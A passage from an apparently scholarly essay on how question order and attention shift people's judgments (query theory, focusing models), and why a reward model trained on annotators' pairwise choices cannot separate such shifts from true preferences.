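Schwarz and Strack (1999) argue in *Reports of Subjective Well-Being* that reports of happiness don't reflect a stable inner state, and that people form them on the spot from whatever information is accessible, which makes them highly sensitive to context. The psychologist Ulrich Schimmack replies on his website, Replication Index, that strong order effects appear in only a few studies, all by Schwarz and Strack, and that other researchers have found much weaker effects, which were often not statistically reliable. He cites a 2005 meta-analysis that he wrote with Shigehiro Oishi, so he is partly defending his own work. But Strack and colleagues themselves cite an earlier review, by Schuman and Kalton, which concluded that order effects are less common than one might expect.

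In 2018, researchers in many laboratories repeated the relationship experiment with 7,460 people. The table shows their results alongside those of the original experiments and a web experiment reported in *Question order sensitivity of subjective well-being measures* (Lee, McClain and colleagues, 2016).

| Experiment | Specific question | People | Correlation, general first | Correlation, specific first |
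|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strack and colleagues | Happiness with dating | About 60 per group | 0.16 | 0.55 |
| Strack and colleagues | Dates per month | 60 per group | −0.12 | 0.66 |
| Schwarz and colleagues | Relationship | 100 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| Lee and colleagues | Health | 648 in three groups | 0.31 | 0.64 |
| 2018 repetition | Relationship | 7,460 | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| 2018 repetition, only those who did this task first | Relationship | 470 | 0.41 | 0.41 |

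The 2018 repetition found an effect in the opposite direction from the original experiment. After Fisher's transformation, which statisticians use to compare correlations and which stretches the scale near 1, the gap between correlations was 0.48 in the original (95% interval 0.07 to 0.88) and −0.07 in the repetition (−0.12 to −0.02). Most participants in 2018 had done other tasks beforehand, which could have obscured the effect of a single question. But among the 470 people who did this task first, the gap was zero, with an interval of −0.18 to 0.18, far below the original estimate.

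A defender of the original finding could appeal to the conventions of conversation. Strack and colleagues wrote that people are more likely to see two questions as belonging together when the questions are asked back to back or share a response format. If some participants in 2018 left the relationship out of their general answer while others gave it more weight, the two effects could have cancelled out. This is possible, but it only helps if the researcher can say beforehand which effect will be larger. Otherwise a rise, a fall and no change in the correlation would all fit the theory.

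Researchers other than Schwarz and Strack have also found strong effects. Lee and colleagues found a gap of 0.44 on the Fisher scale, almost as large as the 1991 gap, and Kaczmarek and colleagues found a marked difference for body satisfaction in a smaller sample.

Lee and colleagues also included a group that most of these experiments lack, in which the questions about health and life were some distance apart. The answers in that group correlated at 0.51, well above the 0.31 found when the health question came immediately after the life question. People who have just evaluated their lives may leave part of that evaluation out when they rate their health, which would lower the correlation. The general-first order may therefore not be the undisturbed baseline that researchers usually take it to be, even though a later question can't affect an earlier answer. If the separated questions are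 used as the baseline instead, the increase in correlation from asking about health first shrinks from 0.44 to 0.20. If the same thing happened in Illinois, the dating experiments exaggerated how much asking about dating first raised the correlation.

People's life satisfaction, relative to that of others, stays reasonably stable over months and years, which fits poorly with the strong claim that people have no stable sense of how their lives are going. This stability doesn't rule out order effects, though. If a survey asks about health before life satisfaction every year, it may influence the answers in the same way each time, and the results will look stable.

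### What makes the effect large, small or reversed

An earlier question affects answers most when its subject applies to the respondent's own life. In Lee and colleagues' health experiment, question order made a larger difference among people with chronic conditions. In a second experiment, they asked 479 people how long they expected to live, either before or after asking whether their parents had died. People who had lost parents gave lower estimates when the questions about parents came first, but the order made no significant difference among people whose parents were alive. Researchers have also found order effects from a marriage question among married respondents but not unmarried ones.

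Lee and colleagues recommend asking about parents first, because parents' longevity helps to predict one's own. This recommendation is based on accuracy, which can be judged only because the estimates can be checked against how long people actually live. They make no such recommendation for health and life satisfaction, and advise researchers to keep those questions apart.

Merely mentioning a consideration often has no effect. Angelini and colleagues randomly assigned participants, mostly economics students in northern Italy, to three versions of a questionnaire. The first went straight to the question about life satisfaction. The second asked them to read a list of six areas of life (income, family, job, friends, romantic relationships and health) before answering that question. The third asked them to rate their satisfaction with each area before rating their satisfaction with life. Reading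 the list changed neither the average nor the spread of the life satisfaction ratings. Rating the six areas raised the average by 0.50 to 0.63 points, from 7.02 on a ten-point scale, and roughly halved the variance.

The null result for the list resembles the failed climate prompt in Schkade and Kahneman's study. Evaluating something seems to matter more than reading its name, although the name of their disease alone had an effect on Smith and colleagues' patients.

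Angelini and colleagues also found that ratings of the six areas predicted life satisfaction much better when people had just given them. The share of the variation in life satisfaction that a regression explained rose from 26% to 59%. They conclude that the specific questions made the general answer more valid. Part of the rise may simply be due to timing. For the 59% figure, people rated the six areas and their lives in the same sitting. For the 26% figure, they rated the six areas 20 days after rating their lives, and their circumstances or moods may have changed in between. Those who had just rated the six areas may also have rated their lives by roughly averaging those ratings, which would explain why the variance fell.

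Asking about several considerations together can also reduce the weight of one of them. Angelini and colleagues found that people in bad health showed a larger rise in life satisfaction after rating the six areas than people in good health did. They suggest that poor health had dominated these people's unprompted judgments, and that rating their friends, families and jobs as well led them to give it less weight. The comparison was exploratory, the sample was young and mostly healthy, and about 40% of the people invited to the second questionnaire had dropped out. People who start with low ratings also have more room to rise. But if the explanation is right, the questionnaire reduced the weight of health even though it included a question about health, which is the opposite of what the first premise predicts.

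The number of specific questions and the way a form introduces them therefore affect both the direction and size of the shift. A subject is most likely to gain weight in the general answer when the form asks only one specific question, the subject matters to the respondent, and the general question seems to open a new topic. If the form presents the two questions as a pair, the respondent may leave the first subject out of the second answer. An annotator who rates a reply's accuracy and then its overall quality could give accuracy extra weight in the second rating or leave it out.

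## Query theory: why the first question counts most

Accessibility explains why students who have just thought about dating take it into account when they rate their lives. It doesn't explain why they would then think less about everything else, and a consideration's weight only matters relative to the others. Eric Johnson, Gerald Häubl and Anat Keinan offered an explanation, query theory, in *Aspects of Endowment* (2007). According to query theory, people value things by asking themselves one question after another and answering each from memory. The first question has the most influence because answering it makes the next one harder to answer.

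### A seller, a chooser and a mug

The theory makes four assumptions:

1. People break a valuation down into simpler questions, or queries, usually without noticing that they do.
2. They put these queries to memory one at a time.
3. The first query brings back more material than later ones, and that material counts for more, because of output interference: recalling some items makes related items harder to recall afterwards.
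4. The task determines which query comes first.

In research on memory for lists, output interference means that people who are prompted to recall part of a memorised list then recall the rest less well. Weber, Johnson and colleagues (2007), in *Asymmetric Discounting in Intertemporal Choice*, cite two likely reasons. Recalling some items seems to suppress competing ones, and the items already recalled keep coming back when the person is looking for others. For example, someone trying to name all their primary-school classmates may keep thinking of the same six.

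Johnson and colleagues developed query theory to explain the endowment effect. In a typical experiment, researchers give some participants a mug and ask for the lowest price they would accept for it. Other participants, the choosers, receive no mug and say how much money they would take instead of one. Both groups end up with either a mug or cash, so they face the same decision, but sellers ask for more. The usual explanation is loss aversion, the idea that people mind losing something more than they enjoy gaining it.

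Query theory instead explains the gap by the order in which people consider their reasons. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a seller and a chooser could each think of four reasons to want the mug and four to want the money. The seller already has the mug, so she first asks herself why she should keep it. She remembers that her old mug is chipped, she needs one at work, this one has a good handle, and it would make a present for her brother. Having thought of these makes it harder to think of reasons to want the money, and she comes up with only two. The chooser starts with the money, finds all four reasons to want it, and then thinks of only two for the mug. They know the same things, but the seller's reasons favour the mug by four to two and the chooser's favour the money by the same margin. In the weighted sum, a reason that never comes to mind has a weight of zero, however much the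 person would care about it if reminded.

To test this account, Johnson and colleagues used real transactions and checked that participants understood them. They asked people to list whatever they thought of while valuing the mug. According to Spälti, Brandt and Zeelenberg's *Memory retrieval processes help explain the incumbency advantage* (2017), sellers began with things that raised the mug's value and would-be buyers with things that lowered it. Johnson and colleagues then told participants which kind to list first. They report that reversing the usual order eliminated the gap between sellers and choosers, though Spälti and colleagues more cautiously say it reduced the gap. Johnson and colleagues also produced a similar gap among people who had no mug, by changing only the order of the queries. Loss aversion doesn't easily explain that result, because these people weren't giving up a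 mug.

### Waiting for a gift certificate

Weber and colleagues applied the theory to patience. People usually demand a lot of extra money to wait for a reward, but will give up much less to receive one early. In the first of three online experiments, half of the 176 volunteers were told they might receive a $50 Amazon gift certificate that day, which they could swap for a larger one in three months. The other half were told they might receive a $75 certificate in three months, which they could swap for a smaller one that day. One participant received a certificate on the terms they had chosen. Everyone had to answer two questions about the procedure correctly before continuing.

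To measure patience, Weber and colleagues found the amount x₁ today that each person considered as good as x₂ in three months, and calculated a yearly discount factor:

d = (x₁/x₂)^(1/t)

where t is the delay in years, here a quarter. A value of 1 means that waiting costs nothing, and lower values mean less patience. The average was 0.34 among people deciding whether to delay and 0.57 among those deciding whether to accelerate. At those rates, a $75 certificate due in three months is worth about $57 today to someone in the delay group and about $65 to someone in the acceleration group.

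Before choosing, participants typed their thoughts one by one. Later they marked each thought as favouring the earlier certificate (impatient), the later one (patient), or neither. Weber and colleagues scored the order by taking the median position of a person's patient thoughts, subtracting the median position of the impatient ones, doubling the result, and dividing by the number of thoughts. Someone who lists two impatient thoughts and then two patient ones scores 2 × (3.5 − 1.5)/4 = 1, and the opposite order gives −1. The delay group averaged 0.22 and the acceleration group −0.18, so both groups tended to start with reasons for what they were due to receive anyway. Impatient thoughts made up 39% of the list in the delay group and 28% in the acceleration group.

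These results fit the theory, but they don't establish that the thoughts caused the choices. Someone who has already decided to take the money now may just be listing reasons to justify that choice. So in the second experiment, Weber and colleagues controlled the order in which people gave their reasons. They asked 112 volunteers for reasons to take the smaller certificate that day and, separately, for reasons to take the larger one later. Half answered in the usual order for their situation, and half in the reverse order.

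| Listing of thoughts | Discount factor, delay | Discount factor, acceleration | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free order (first experiment) | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.23 |
| Usual order, on instruction | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.35 |
| Reverse order, on instruction | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.07 |

With the reverse order, the gap was no longer statistically significant. Weber and colleagues say that the reversal eliminated the asymmetry, but only about 60 people listed their reasons in that order, too few to distinguish a small gap from none. If only the order of the two requests mattered, the gap should have changed direction, but it didn't, and neither did the share of impatient thoughts. Weber and colleagues suggest that people still asked themselves the usual question first, which partly undid the instruction. That is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to refute, since almost any remaining gap could be attributed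 to questions people silently asked themselves.

The third experiment tested for interference without asking anyone to list thoughts. After choosing, participants read short sentences and pressed a key to say whether each was a reason someone had given for this kind of decision or for a different one. "The mug is dusty", for instance, came from another experiment. If people in the delay group had suppressed reasons for waiting, they should have been slower to recognise them. They were slower than the acceleration group to recognise reasons for waiting, and faster to recognise reasons for taking the certificate now. The groups did not differ on sentences about other decisions.

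This makes it unlikely that the earlier results came only from people justifying their choices when asked. But the task followed the choice, so choosing the earlier certificate might itself have made reasons for it easier to recognise. Weber and colleagues also acknowledge that the results could reflect difficulty switching between tasks rather than suppression of memories. The distinction matters less for a form than for a theory of memory, because either mechanism would give the first question an advantage.

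Appelt, Hardisty and Weber extended the work to losses in *Asymmetric discounting of gains and losses* (2011). They found that the contrast between delaying and accelerating differed between gains and losses, and that reversing the order in which people considered the options removed this difference.

### Mayors, taxes and an epidemic

Spälti and colleagues, who had not developed the theory, tested it on a choice between two candidates for mayor. Participants judged two unfamiliar alternatives from short written descriptions, which is closer to an annotator's task than pricing a mug. Each description gave a candidate's background, experience and platform, and the researchers randomly varied which candidate they called the incumbent. In the first experiment, with 256 people, participants preferred whichever candidate had that label and tended to list reasons in his favour first.

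In a second experiment, some participants listed their reasons freely. Others had to give two reasons supporting the incumbent and then two supporting the challenger, or the reverse. Spälti and colleagues measured the incumbent's advantage with Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. It was 0.75 when people listed reasons freely, 1.48 when they began with the incumbent and 0.49 when they began with the challenger. Beginning with the challenger therefore reduced the advantage by about a third on this measure, though Spälti and colleagues describe the reduction as almost a half.

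The instructions asked for two reasons on each side, so the result can't be explained simply by one candidate attracting a longer list. The reasons people gave first seem to have counted for more, or to have been better ones. But 100 people, more than a quarter of those who received instructions about order, did not follow them, and Spälti and colleagues left them out, leaving 427. This could have exaggerated the effect, because the groups were no longer quite the ones that random assignment had created. A firm supporter of the incumbent might be unwilling to begin with reasons for the challenger, and removing such people from the reverse-order group would lower the incumbent's advantage there. Removing firm supporters of the challenger from the other group would raise the incumbent's advantage in that group.

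A third experiment, with 713 people, gave the candidates political positions. Participants preferred the candidate who shared their ideology, even over an incumbent, and thought of reasons for that candidate earlier. What a person cares about can therefore determine which query comes first. Hardisty, Johnson and Weber found something similar in *A Dirty Word or a Dirty World?* (2010), where they described the same surcharge on a product as either a carbon tax or a carbon offset. According to *Risky choice frames shift the structure and emotional valence of internal arguments* (Wall, Crookes and colleagues, 2020), the label changed the arguments that Republicans produced but not those that Democrats produced. A prompt to think about one consideration first may have no effect on someone who would have started with it anyway.

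Wall and colleagues' own experiments used a well-known problem about a disease expected to kill 720 people. One programme would certainly save 240 of them. The other has a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Of the participants who read this version, 71% chose the certain programme. Others read that 480 people would die under that programme, which is the same outcome, and 55% of them chose it. This is a framing effect, a change in people's choices caused by describing the same options differently.

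People who read about lives saved also listed more arguments for the certain programme, and tended to list them earlier. On average, they listed 1.18 more arguments for the certain programme than for the gamble, while people who read about deaths listed 0.41 more. When Wall and colleagues controlled which arguments people produced first, the framing effect weakened.

One alternative explanation is fuzzy-trace theory, which holds that people remember only the gist of each option. "Some people are saved" sounds better than "some people are saved or no one is", while "some people die" sounds worse than "some people die or no one does". This accounts for the basic result without reference to the order of arguments. It also explains why the framing effect shrinks when researchers leave out the part about the gamble saving nobody. But Wall and colleagues point out that their theory, unlike the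 alternatives, predicts what happens when someone changes the order of the arguments.

### How much of the effect comes from order

*A meta-analysis of query theory, a psychological process account of framing effects* (Composto, Duncan and colleagues, 2025) combined results from 27 papers. Its coauthors include Johnson and Weber, who helped develop the theory. Across 11,202 participants, framing changed the order of people's queries by d = 0.34 (95% interval 0.27 to 0.41). Manipulating query order reduced the effect of framing on choice from d = 0.92 (0.74 to 1.09) to d = 0.39 (0.25 to 0.53). Each of these last two estimates is based on about 1,700 people.

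The drop is good evidence that the order of people's thoughts affects their choices, because researchers controlled that order. The remaining effect of 0.39 is evidence that order isn't the whole explanation. If it were, instructions that fully reversed the order should have reversed the framing effect to about −0.92, and instructions that only cancelled the usual order should have reduced it to near zero. The interval around 0.39 excludes both values.

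How much order does explain depends on what the instructions do to people's silent queries. Suppose a framing effect is the sum of a part F that has nothing to do with order and a part Q that comes from order. If the instructions turn Q around completely, then

F + Q = 0.92 and F − Q = 0.39

which gives F = 0.655 and Q = 0.265, so order accounts for 29% of the effect. If the instructions only cancel Q, then F is 0.39 and Q is 0.53, or 58%. If people largely carry on with their usual order whatever they are told, the true share could be higher still. The two averages can't tell us which of these is right.

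In their second experiment, Weber and colleagues compared people told to follow the usual order with people told to reverse it. Spälti and colleagues found that telling people to follow the usual order roughly doubled the incumbent's advantage. Comparing the two instructed groups therefore shows how far instructions can move people, but it may exaggerate how much order contributes when nobody gives instructions.

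Composto and colleagues also report that the effect of the frame shrinks but doesn't disappear when the analysis includes the order and content of people's queries, which means the queries partially mediate it. In Weber and colleagues' first experiment, the coefficient for delaying rather than accelerating fell from 0.34 to 0.26 when they added a measure of how prominent impatient thoughts were, so the thoughts seem to account for about a quarter of the effect. In Wall and colleagues' first study, by contrast, the frame had no significant effect of its own once the analysis included the arguments.

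Such figures can be too high or too low. As in the California study, a mediation analysis can't show which came first, in this case the thoughts or the preference. If the preference came first, the mediated share is too large. This is a concern in the candidate study, where participants classified their reasons only after stating their preference, and the balance of reasons correlated with that preference at 0.83. On the other hand, three or four typed sentences are a crude record of what someone thought. Errors in that record make the mediated share too small, so an unmediated remainder doesn't prove that another process was involved. We would expect partial mediation if query theory were partly true, but also if it were entirely true and researchers measured thoughts badly.

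The first premise of the argument about AI training requires only that asking people to think about something first can change their judgment. The experiments that control what people think about first support this more directly than the mediation analyses do. The premise can hold even if query theory doesn't fully explain any framing effect.

### From reasons for an option to criteria on a form

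Suppose an annotator rates the accuracy of two replies and then judges which is better overall. Query theory predicts that the accuracy question will act as the first query. The annotator thinks of a wrong date in Reply B and a well-chosen source in Reply A. These points are still in mind when the overall question arrives, and they make it harder to think of others, such as Reply B's clearer explanation or kinder tone. Accuracy then gets more weight in the verdict than it would have if the overall question had come first.

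This prediction is inferred from experiments with mugs, gift certificates, mayoral candidates and imaginary epidemics, which are quite different from annotation. Most of the experiments asked people for reasons to choose a particular option, so starting with one option helped that option. A question about accuracy doesn't name an option, so it should help whichever reply is more accurate and have little effect when the two are equally accurate. The shift might therefore not show up in the overall share of votes, just as it didn't show up in the averages in the Illinois dating experiments.

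*Question Order Effects in Multidimensional Risk Perception Measurement* (2025), a survey experiment, comes somewhat closer to a form with several criteria. It compared two orders of questions about exposure to a risk and susceptibility to it. The coefficient linking exposure to susceptibility was 0.19 when the susceptibility questions came first and 0.33 when the exposure questions came first. The difference accounted for only about half a percent of the variance, and susceptibility is another specific judgment, whereas an annotator would give an overall verdict. Anchoring could also have produced the same result, so the experiment doesn't show whether output interference was responsible.

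Query theory's more distinctive prediction is that other considerations should lose weight because people fail to think of them. An annotator who had just rated accuracy should mention fewer points about tone when explaining the verdict. If annotators mentioned tone as often as before and accuracy still gained weight, something other than output interference would have to explain it. The theory also implies that the first criterion on a form should have the most influence, even if annotators rate every criterion before giving a verdict. Under query theory, annotators also have no reason to leave accuracy out of the verdict, as they would under the conversational rule against repetition.

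The main reason to doubt that query theory applies to annotators is that they may hardly need memory. Weber and colleagues assume that people stored the relevant information long before they had to decide, as someone pricing a mug has years of experience with mugs. An annotator can reread both replies and notice again which explanation is clearer. Interference should therefore be weakest for qualities visible on the page, such as length or layout, and stronger when the annotator has to think of something the replies don't contain, such as a fact that both omit or a reader who might take the advice badly.

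## What a reward model learns when attention sets the weights

Suppose a question on a form makes annotators give warmth more weight, by crowding out other thoughts or in some other way. The argument's third premise is that a model trained only on their choices can't separate this shift from their preference. This is largely algebra, so we can check it more exactly than a claim about psychology.

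Take a new pair of responses, again with invented numbers. Annotators give accuracy a weight of 0.6 and warmth a weight of 0.4. Response A scores 3 on accuracy and 1 on warmth, and Response B scores 2 and 2.2. The weighted sums are

u(A) = 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.20

u(B) = 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 2.2 = 2.08

so A leads by 0.12, and under the Bradley-Terry model 53% of annotators choose it. If a prior question doubles the weight on warmth to 0.8, the totals become 2.60 and 2.96. B now leads by 0.36, and A's share falls to 41%.

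### More answers make the wrong weight more precise

A learner that knows how accurate and warm each response is can work out the weights once it has a second pair. Suppose annotators also compare two responses that are equally warm but one point apart on accuracy. The log odds of choosing the more accurate one are 0.6, which is the weight on accuracy. For A and B, the log odds after the question are −0.36, so the weight on warmth, w, must satisfy

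0.6 × 1 − w × 1.2 = −0.36

which gives w = 0.8. With a hundred answers on each pair, a 95% interval for w runs from about 0.3 to 1.3 and still includes the original 0.4. With ten thousand answers on each pair, it runs from 0.75 to 0.85. The extra answers have ruled out the weight that annotators had before anyone asked them about warmth. Nothing in the data would look suspicious.

The question may appear on only some of the forms. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses "hidden context" for anything that affects annotators' judgments but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the day of the week. An unrecorded prior question fits this definition. If half of the annotators saw the question about warmth, A's share is the average of 53% and 41%, or 47%, and B still wins.

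As a remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues propose learning a range of possible scores for each response instead of a single number. They tried this on data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, and the method detected that the data mixed two standards. It might also detect that something unrecorded had divided annotators over warm responses, but a developer couldn't use it to determine which group's answers to trust. It also couldn't detect the question's effect if every form contained the question, because the question wouldn't have divided the annotators.

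### How a comparison can direct attention

A pairwise comparison can also direct attention by itself, without any prior question. The economists Kőszegi and Szeidl, in *A Model of Focusing in Economic Choice* (2013), turned this idea into a formula. A person choosing among several options maximises

sum of g(Δ_k) × u_k

where u_k is the value of an option on consideration k, and Δ_k is the spread, the gap between the best and worst options on that consideration. The function g rises with the spread, so people give more weight to whatever the options differ on most. In the notation of the weighted sum, u_k is w_k x_k, and g multiplies a weight that the person already has.

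Kőszegi and Szeidl assume that the plain sum, without g, measures how good an option is for the person. They reason that focus distorts the choice but not the experience that follows it, much as in the California study.

In the simplest version, the weight equals the spread. Suppose the first response is better by 3 on accuracy, and the second is better by 2 on clarity and by 2 on tone. The second response wins 4 to 3 on the plain sum. With the focus weights, the first response gets 3 × 3 = 9 and the second gets 2 × 2 + 2 × 2 = 8, so the first wins.

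Kőszegi and Szeidl call this a bias toward concentration. Their example is a laptop that costs either $899 now or $39 a month for 24 months, a total of $936. If we ignore the benefit of paying later, the single payment is the better deal. But the buyer will choose the instalments if g(899) is more than 936/899 times g(39), that is, if the large payment gets just over 4% more weight than each small one.

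For preference data, the model predicts that annotators will favour a response with one conspicuous strength over one that is somewhat better in several ways. It does not predict the reversal between A and B. When each response has a single advantage, the larger advantage also gets the larger weight, and Kőszegi and Szeidl prove that people then choose the better option. A's advantage on accuracy is worth 0.6 and B's on warmth is worth 0.48. Weighting each by its own size gives 0.36 and 0.23, so A still wins. B can win only if something other than the spread, such as a question, adds weight to warmth.

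The prediction also depends on what counts as one consideration, which the person applying the model has to decide. Kőszegi and Szeidl acknowledge that a seller might make the instalments look smaller by describing them as $1.28 a day. Similarly, if an annotation form has one item for "communication" instead of separate items for clarity and tone, annotators may see a single advantage of 4, which would outweigh the advantage of 3 on accuracy.

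### Choices that go in a circle

When weights depend on the pair being compared, annotators' choices can contradict one another. The table shows three invented responses that annotators have rated from 1 to 5 on three qualities.

| Response | Accuracy | Clarity | Tone | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 4 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| Y | 1 | 4 | 3 | 8 |
| Z | 3 | 1 | 5 | 9 |

If weight equals spread, X beats Y by 9 to 8 because of its accuracy, Y beats Z by 9 to 8 because of its clarity, and Z beats X by 16 to 2 because of its tone. No three scores can reproduce these results, since X would have to score higher than Y, Y higher than Z, and Z higher than X. Choices made under the focusing model can therefore show that no fixed set of weights produced them. A prior question that raises the weight on warmth by the same amount in every comparison would not create such a cycle.

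In *Preference Modeling with Context-Dependent Salient Features*, Bower and Balzano (2020) study a similar model, in which people compare two items only on the few features that differ most. In an experiment they cite, people judged which of two legislative districts had the more compact shape. District A beat District B in 100% of comparisons, and B beat District C in 67%, but A beat C in only 70%. Under the Bradley-Terry model, A should have beaten C at least as often as it beat B. Bower and Balzano suggest that one feature, how far a district's outline bends inwards, stands out when people compare A with either of the others but not when they compare B with C.

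They also prove that a learner can recover the true weights from such choices if it is given every item's features and the features people use to compare each pair, and if the differences people attend to cover every feature in enough combinations. This is an exception to the third premise, because the weights can be recovered even though attention distorts the choices. But the developer has to know the rule that directs attention. For a form, that would mean knowing which question each annotator saw and how much it changed the weights.

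### Does a wider spread attract weight?

Kőszegi and Szeidl knew of no direct evidence for the exact form of their assumption, and a rival theory predicts the opposite, that a wider spread makes a given difference count for less. For example, a $50,000 difference between two houses may seem large when all the houses on the market are priced within $100,000 of one another, and trivial when prices vary by $2 million.

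*Range Effects in Economic Choice* (Bondi, Csaba and colleagues, 2025) reviews experiments that support each theory. In *Range-Dependent Attribute Weighting in Consumer Choice*, Somerville (2022) varied the prices of high- and low-quality versions of several products and found that people bought more when a price increase widened the range. Adding a seemingly irrelevant option made the average participant willing to pay about 17% more. In *Differences Attract*, Andersson, Ingebretsen Carlson and Wengström (2016) tested the focusing model directly by asking participants to choose between streams of payments. Participants were more likely to choose an option when other options widened the range of payments on the date when it paid best. According to Bondi and colleagues, this effect weakened when participants saw numbers instead of graphs or had to wait before answering.

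Bondi and colleagues suspected that the direction depends on how complicated the choice is. They asked 1,603 people online to rank four work contracts. Two were the same for everyone, one paying £2.20 for counting symbols in 9 images and the other £2.70 for 12 images. The other two widened either the range of pay or the range of work. If people give more weight to an attribute when its range is wider, those who see a wide range of pay should be less willing to accept the £2.20 contract.

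When the contracts listed only pay and one task, the range made almost no difference. The lower-paid contract ranked above the other for 48.1% of people who saw a wide range of work and 47.3% of those who saw a wide range of pay. When the researchers added two more tasks to every contract, these figures were 43.4% and 30.5%, a gap of 12.9 points in the direction that the focusing model predicts. The gap was 9.5 points in a later one-task version in which people received a bonus for answering within 30 seconds. The evidence that time pressure itself increased the gap is weaker (p = 0.08). An earlier experiment with a similar two-part choice found an effect of about 10 points in the opposite direction.

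Two long replies can differ in many ways, and annotators may be in a hurry, so annotation is probably closer to the conditions in which focusing appeared. But the contract experiment widened the range by changing other options, and an annotator usually sees only two replies. With two replies, the range on accuracy can't widen unless the difference between them does. The experiment is therefore better evidence for the general idea that large differences attract weight than for any particular formula for pairs.

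Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, compared judging responses in pairs with scoring them separately, although their judges were language models. They recorded which of two responses each of four open models preferred, then rewrote the losing response to make it more assertive, wordier or more flattering. The models switched to the rewritten response in about 35% of cases when they compared the two side by side, but in only 9% when they scored each one separately from 1 to 7.

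In another test, both responses followed every formatting instruction, and the prompt told the judges to consider nothing else. When the judges scored each response separately, the scores tied in 85% to 93% of cases. In direct comparisons, they called a tie at most 7% of the time, even though the prompt allowed it. A seven-point scale can hide small differences, which may explain some of the contrast. Still, these judges gave weight to irrelevant features mainly when they compared the responses directly, even though no earlier question had asked about those features. The test does not show whether human annotators do the same.

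### Attention to the whole comparison

The model that Xing analyses uses "attention" in a different sense, which is easy to confuse with the weight of one consideration. In this model,

log odds = default + attention × true difference

The true difference is how much better one response is than the other when someone has considered everything relevant. Attention is a non-negative number that multiplies this whole difference. The default covers anything that favours one response regardless of the true difference, including the order of the responses and how noticeable each one is.

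The formula is based on the theory of rational inattention, in which people weigh the benefit of choosing well against the effort of gathering information, and attend less when that effort is greater. Xing uses the formula as an approximation that the theory motivates but doesn't strictly imply.

A near-even vote can therefore have two causes. Suppose one of two replies about a medicine contains a dangerous error that few annotators notice. If the true difference between the replies is 2 and attention is 0.1, the log odds are 0.2, and 55% choose the safer reply. Two replies with a true difference of 0.2 and attention of 1 would give the same 55%. Xing describes the first comparison as hard because the difference is hidden and the second as hard because the difference is small. A Bradley-Terry model gives both pairs the same small difference in score.

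Raising the weight on warmth shifted the majority from Response A to Response B, which lower attention can't do. If annotators give the comparison half as much attention, A's log odds fall from 0.12 to 0.06 and its share falls from 53% to 51.5%. With no attention at all, its share is 50%.

In Xing's formula, the effect of the prior question therefore belongs in the default. The extra 0.4 of weight adds 0.4 to A's total and 0.88 to B's. The default is the difference, 0.4 − 0.88 = −0.48, so the log odds are −0.48 + 1 × 0.12 = −0.36, as before.

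### When scores can reproduce the choices

Xing proves that a set of scores can reproduce the log odds exactly if, and only if, the log odds add up to zero around every loop of comparisons. For three responses, this means

log odds(A over B) + log odds(B over C) + log odds(C over A) = 0

The condition is necessary because each log odds is a difference between two scores, so around a loop every score is added once and subtracted once. It is also sufficient. If the log odds around every loop add up to zero, we can give one response a score of zero and find any other response's score by adding up the log odds along any path between them, since every path gives the same total.

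If attention is the same for every pair, the choices pass this test, because attention then only rescales the scores. They also pass if the default is a difference between two scores, one for each response, as in Xing's examples of a general liking for familiar formats or short answers. In that case, the fitted reward includes the default, and the choices give no sign of it.

Doubling the weight on warmth produces a default of this kind. Suppose Response C scores 1 on accuracy and 3 on warmth. With the original weights, the totals are 2.20 for A, 2.08 for B and 1.80 for C. After the question, they are 2.60, 2.96 and 3.00, which reverses the ranking. The log odds around the loop are −0.36, −0.04 and 0.40, which still add up to zero, so a developer who checked the data for contradictions would find none.

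Differences in attention between pairs usually break the condition. Developers can fit a Bradley-Terry model anyway, and Xing gives an example in which the majority prefers the better response in every pair but the fitted ranking is wrong. The example has three responses, D, E and F, with true scores of 2, 1 and 0. There are no defaults, and annotators compare each pair equally often. The table uses one of the scales at which Xing reports the reversal, and its last column comes from solving the equations for the best fit.

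| Pair | True difference | Attention | Log odds | Actual share for the first response | Share that the fitted scores predict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D over E | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 60% | 47% |
| D over F | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% | 73% |
| E over F | 1 | 2 | 2 | 88% | 75% |

The log odds around the loop add up to 0.4 + 2 − 0.4 = 2 rather than 0, so no scores fit exactly. The best-fitting scores are about 0.98 for D, 1.11 for E and 0 for F, which puts D second even though it wins both of its comparisons.

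A theorem from Siththaranjan and colleagues explains why. When annotators compare all pairs equally often, a Bradley-Terry model with enough data ranks responses by their average share of the vote against the others, which is equivalent to the Borda count voting rule. D averages 60%, but E averages 64% because its 88% against F outweighs its 40% against D. Annotators found it easy to see that E was better than F, and that ease raises E's score as if E were a better response.

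The fitted ranking also depends on which comparisons the developer collects. If annotators compared D with E twice as often as each of the other pairs, D would rank first, even with the same preferences. An imperfect fit can still produce the correct order. In the focusing example, two of the three majorities are wrong. But if the log odds for X, Y and Z are proportional to the margins and annotators compare each pair equally often, the fitted ranking is Z, Y, X, which is correct.

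### What the choices alone can't identify

Xing proves that, without further assumptions, even a better model can't recover the true ranking from the same choices. Any true scores and any levels of attention fit the data perfectly if the default for each pair is set to whatever is left of the log odds. The table gives three explanations of the 41% who choose Response A after the question about warmth.

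| True difference (A minus B) | Attention | Default | Log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 1 | −0.48 | −0.36 |
| −0.36 | 1 | 0 | −0.36 |
| −3.6 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.36 |

In the first explanation, A is better and the form favoured B. In the second, B is slightly better. In the third, B is much better but annotators barely noticed. A larger model or more answers won't show which explanation is right. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) similarly concludes that, in preference training generally, the learned reward is only partly identified and depends on how the method combines people's judgments.

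This general result may seem too easy, because Xing allows attention and defaults to differ for every pair, and with that much freedom almost any theory fits any data. Real annotators are presumably more regular. If we assume there are no defaults, for example, the true scores must agree with every majority, although the sizes of the differences between them remain unknown.

But that assumption is unsafe when a form has just drawn attention to warmth. The question also adds the same amount of weight to warmth in every comparison, so assuming that annotators behave consistently doesn't help. The third premise holds here without any of the freedom that Xing's general proof allows.

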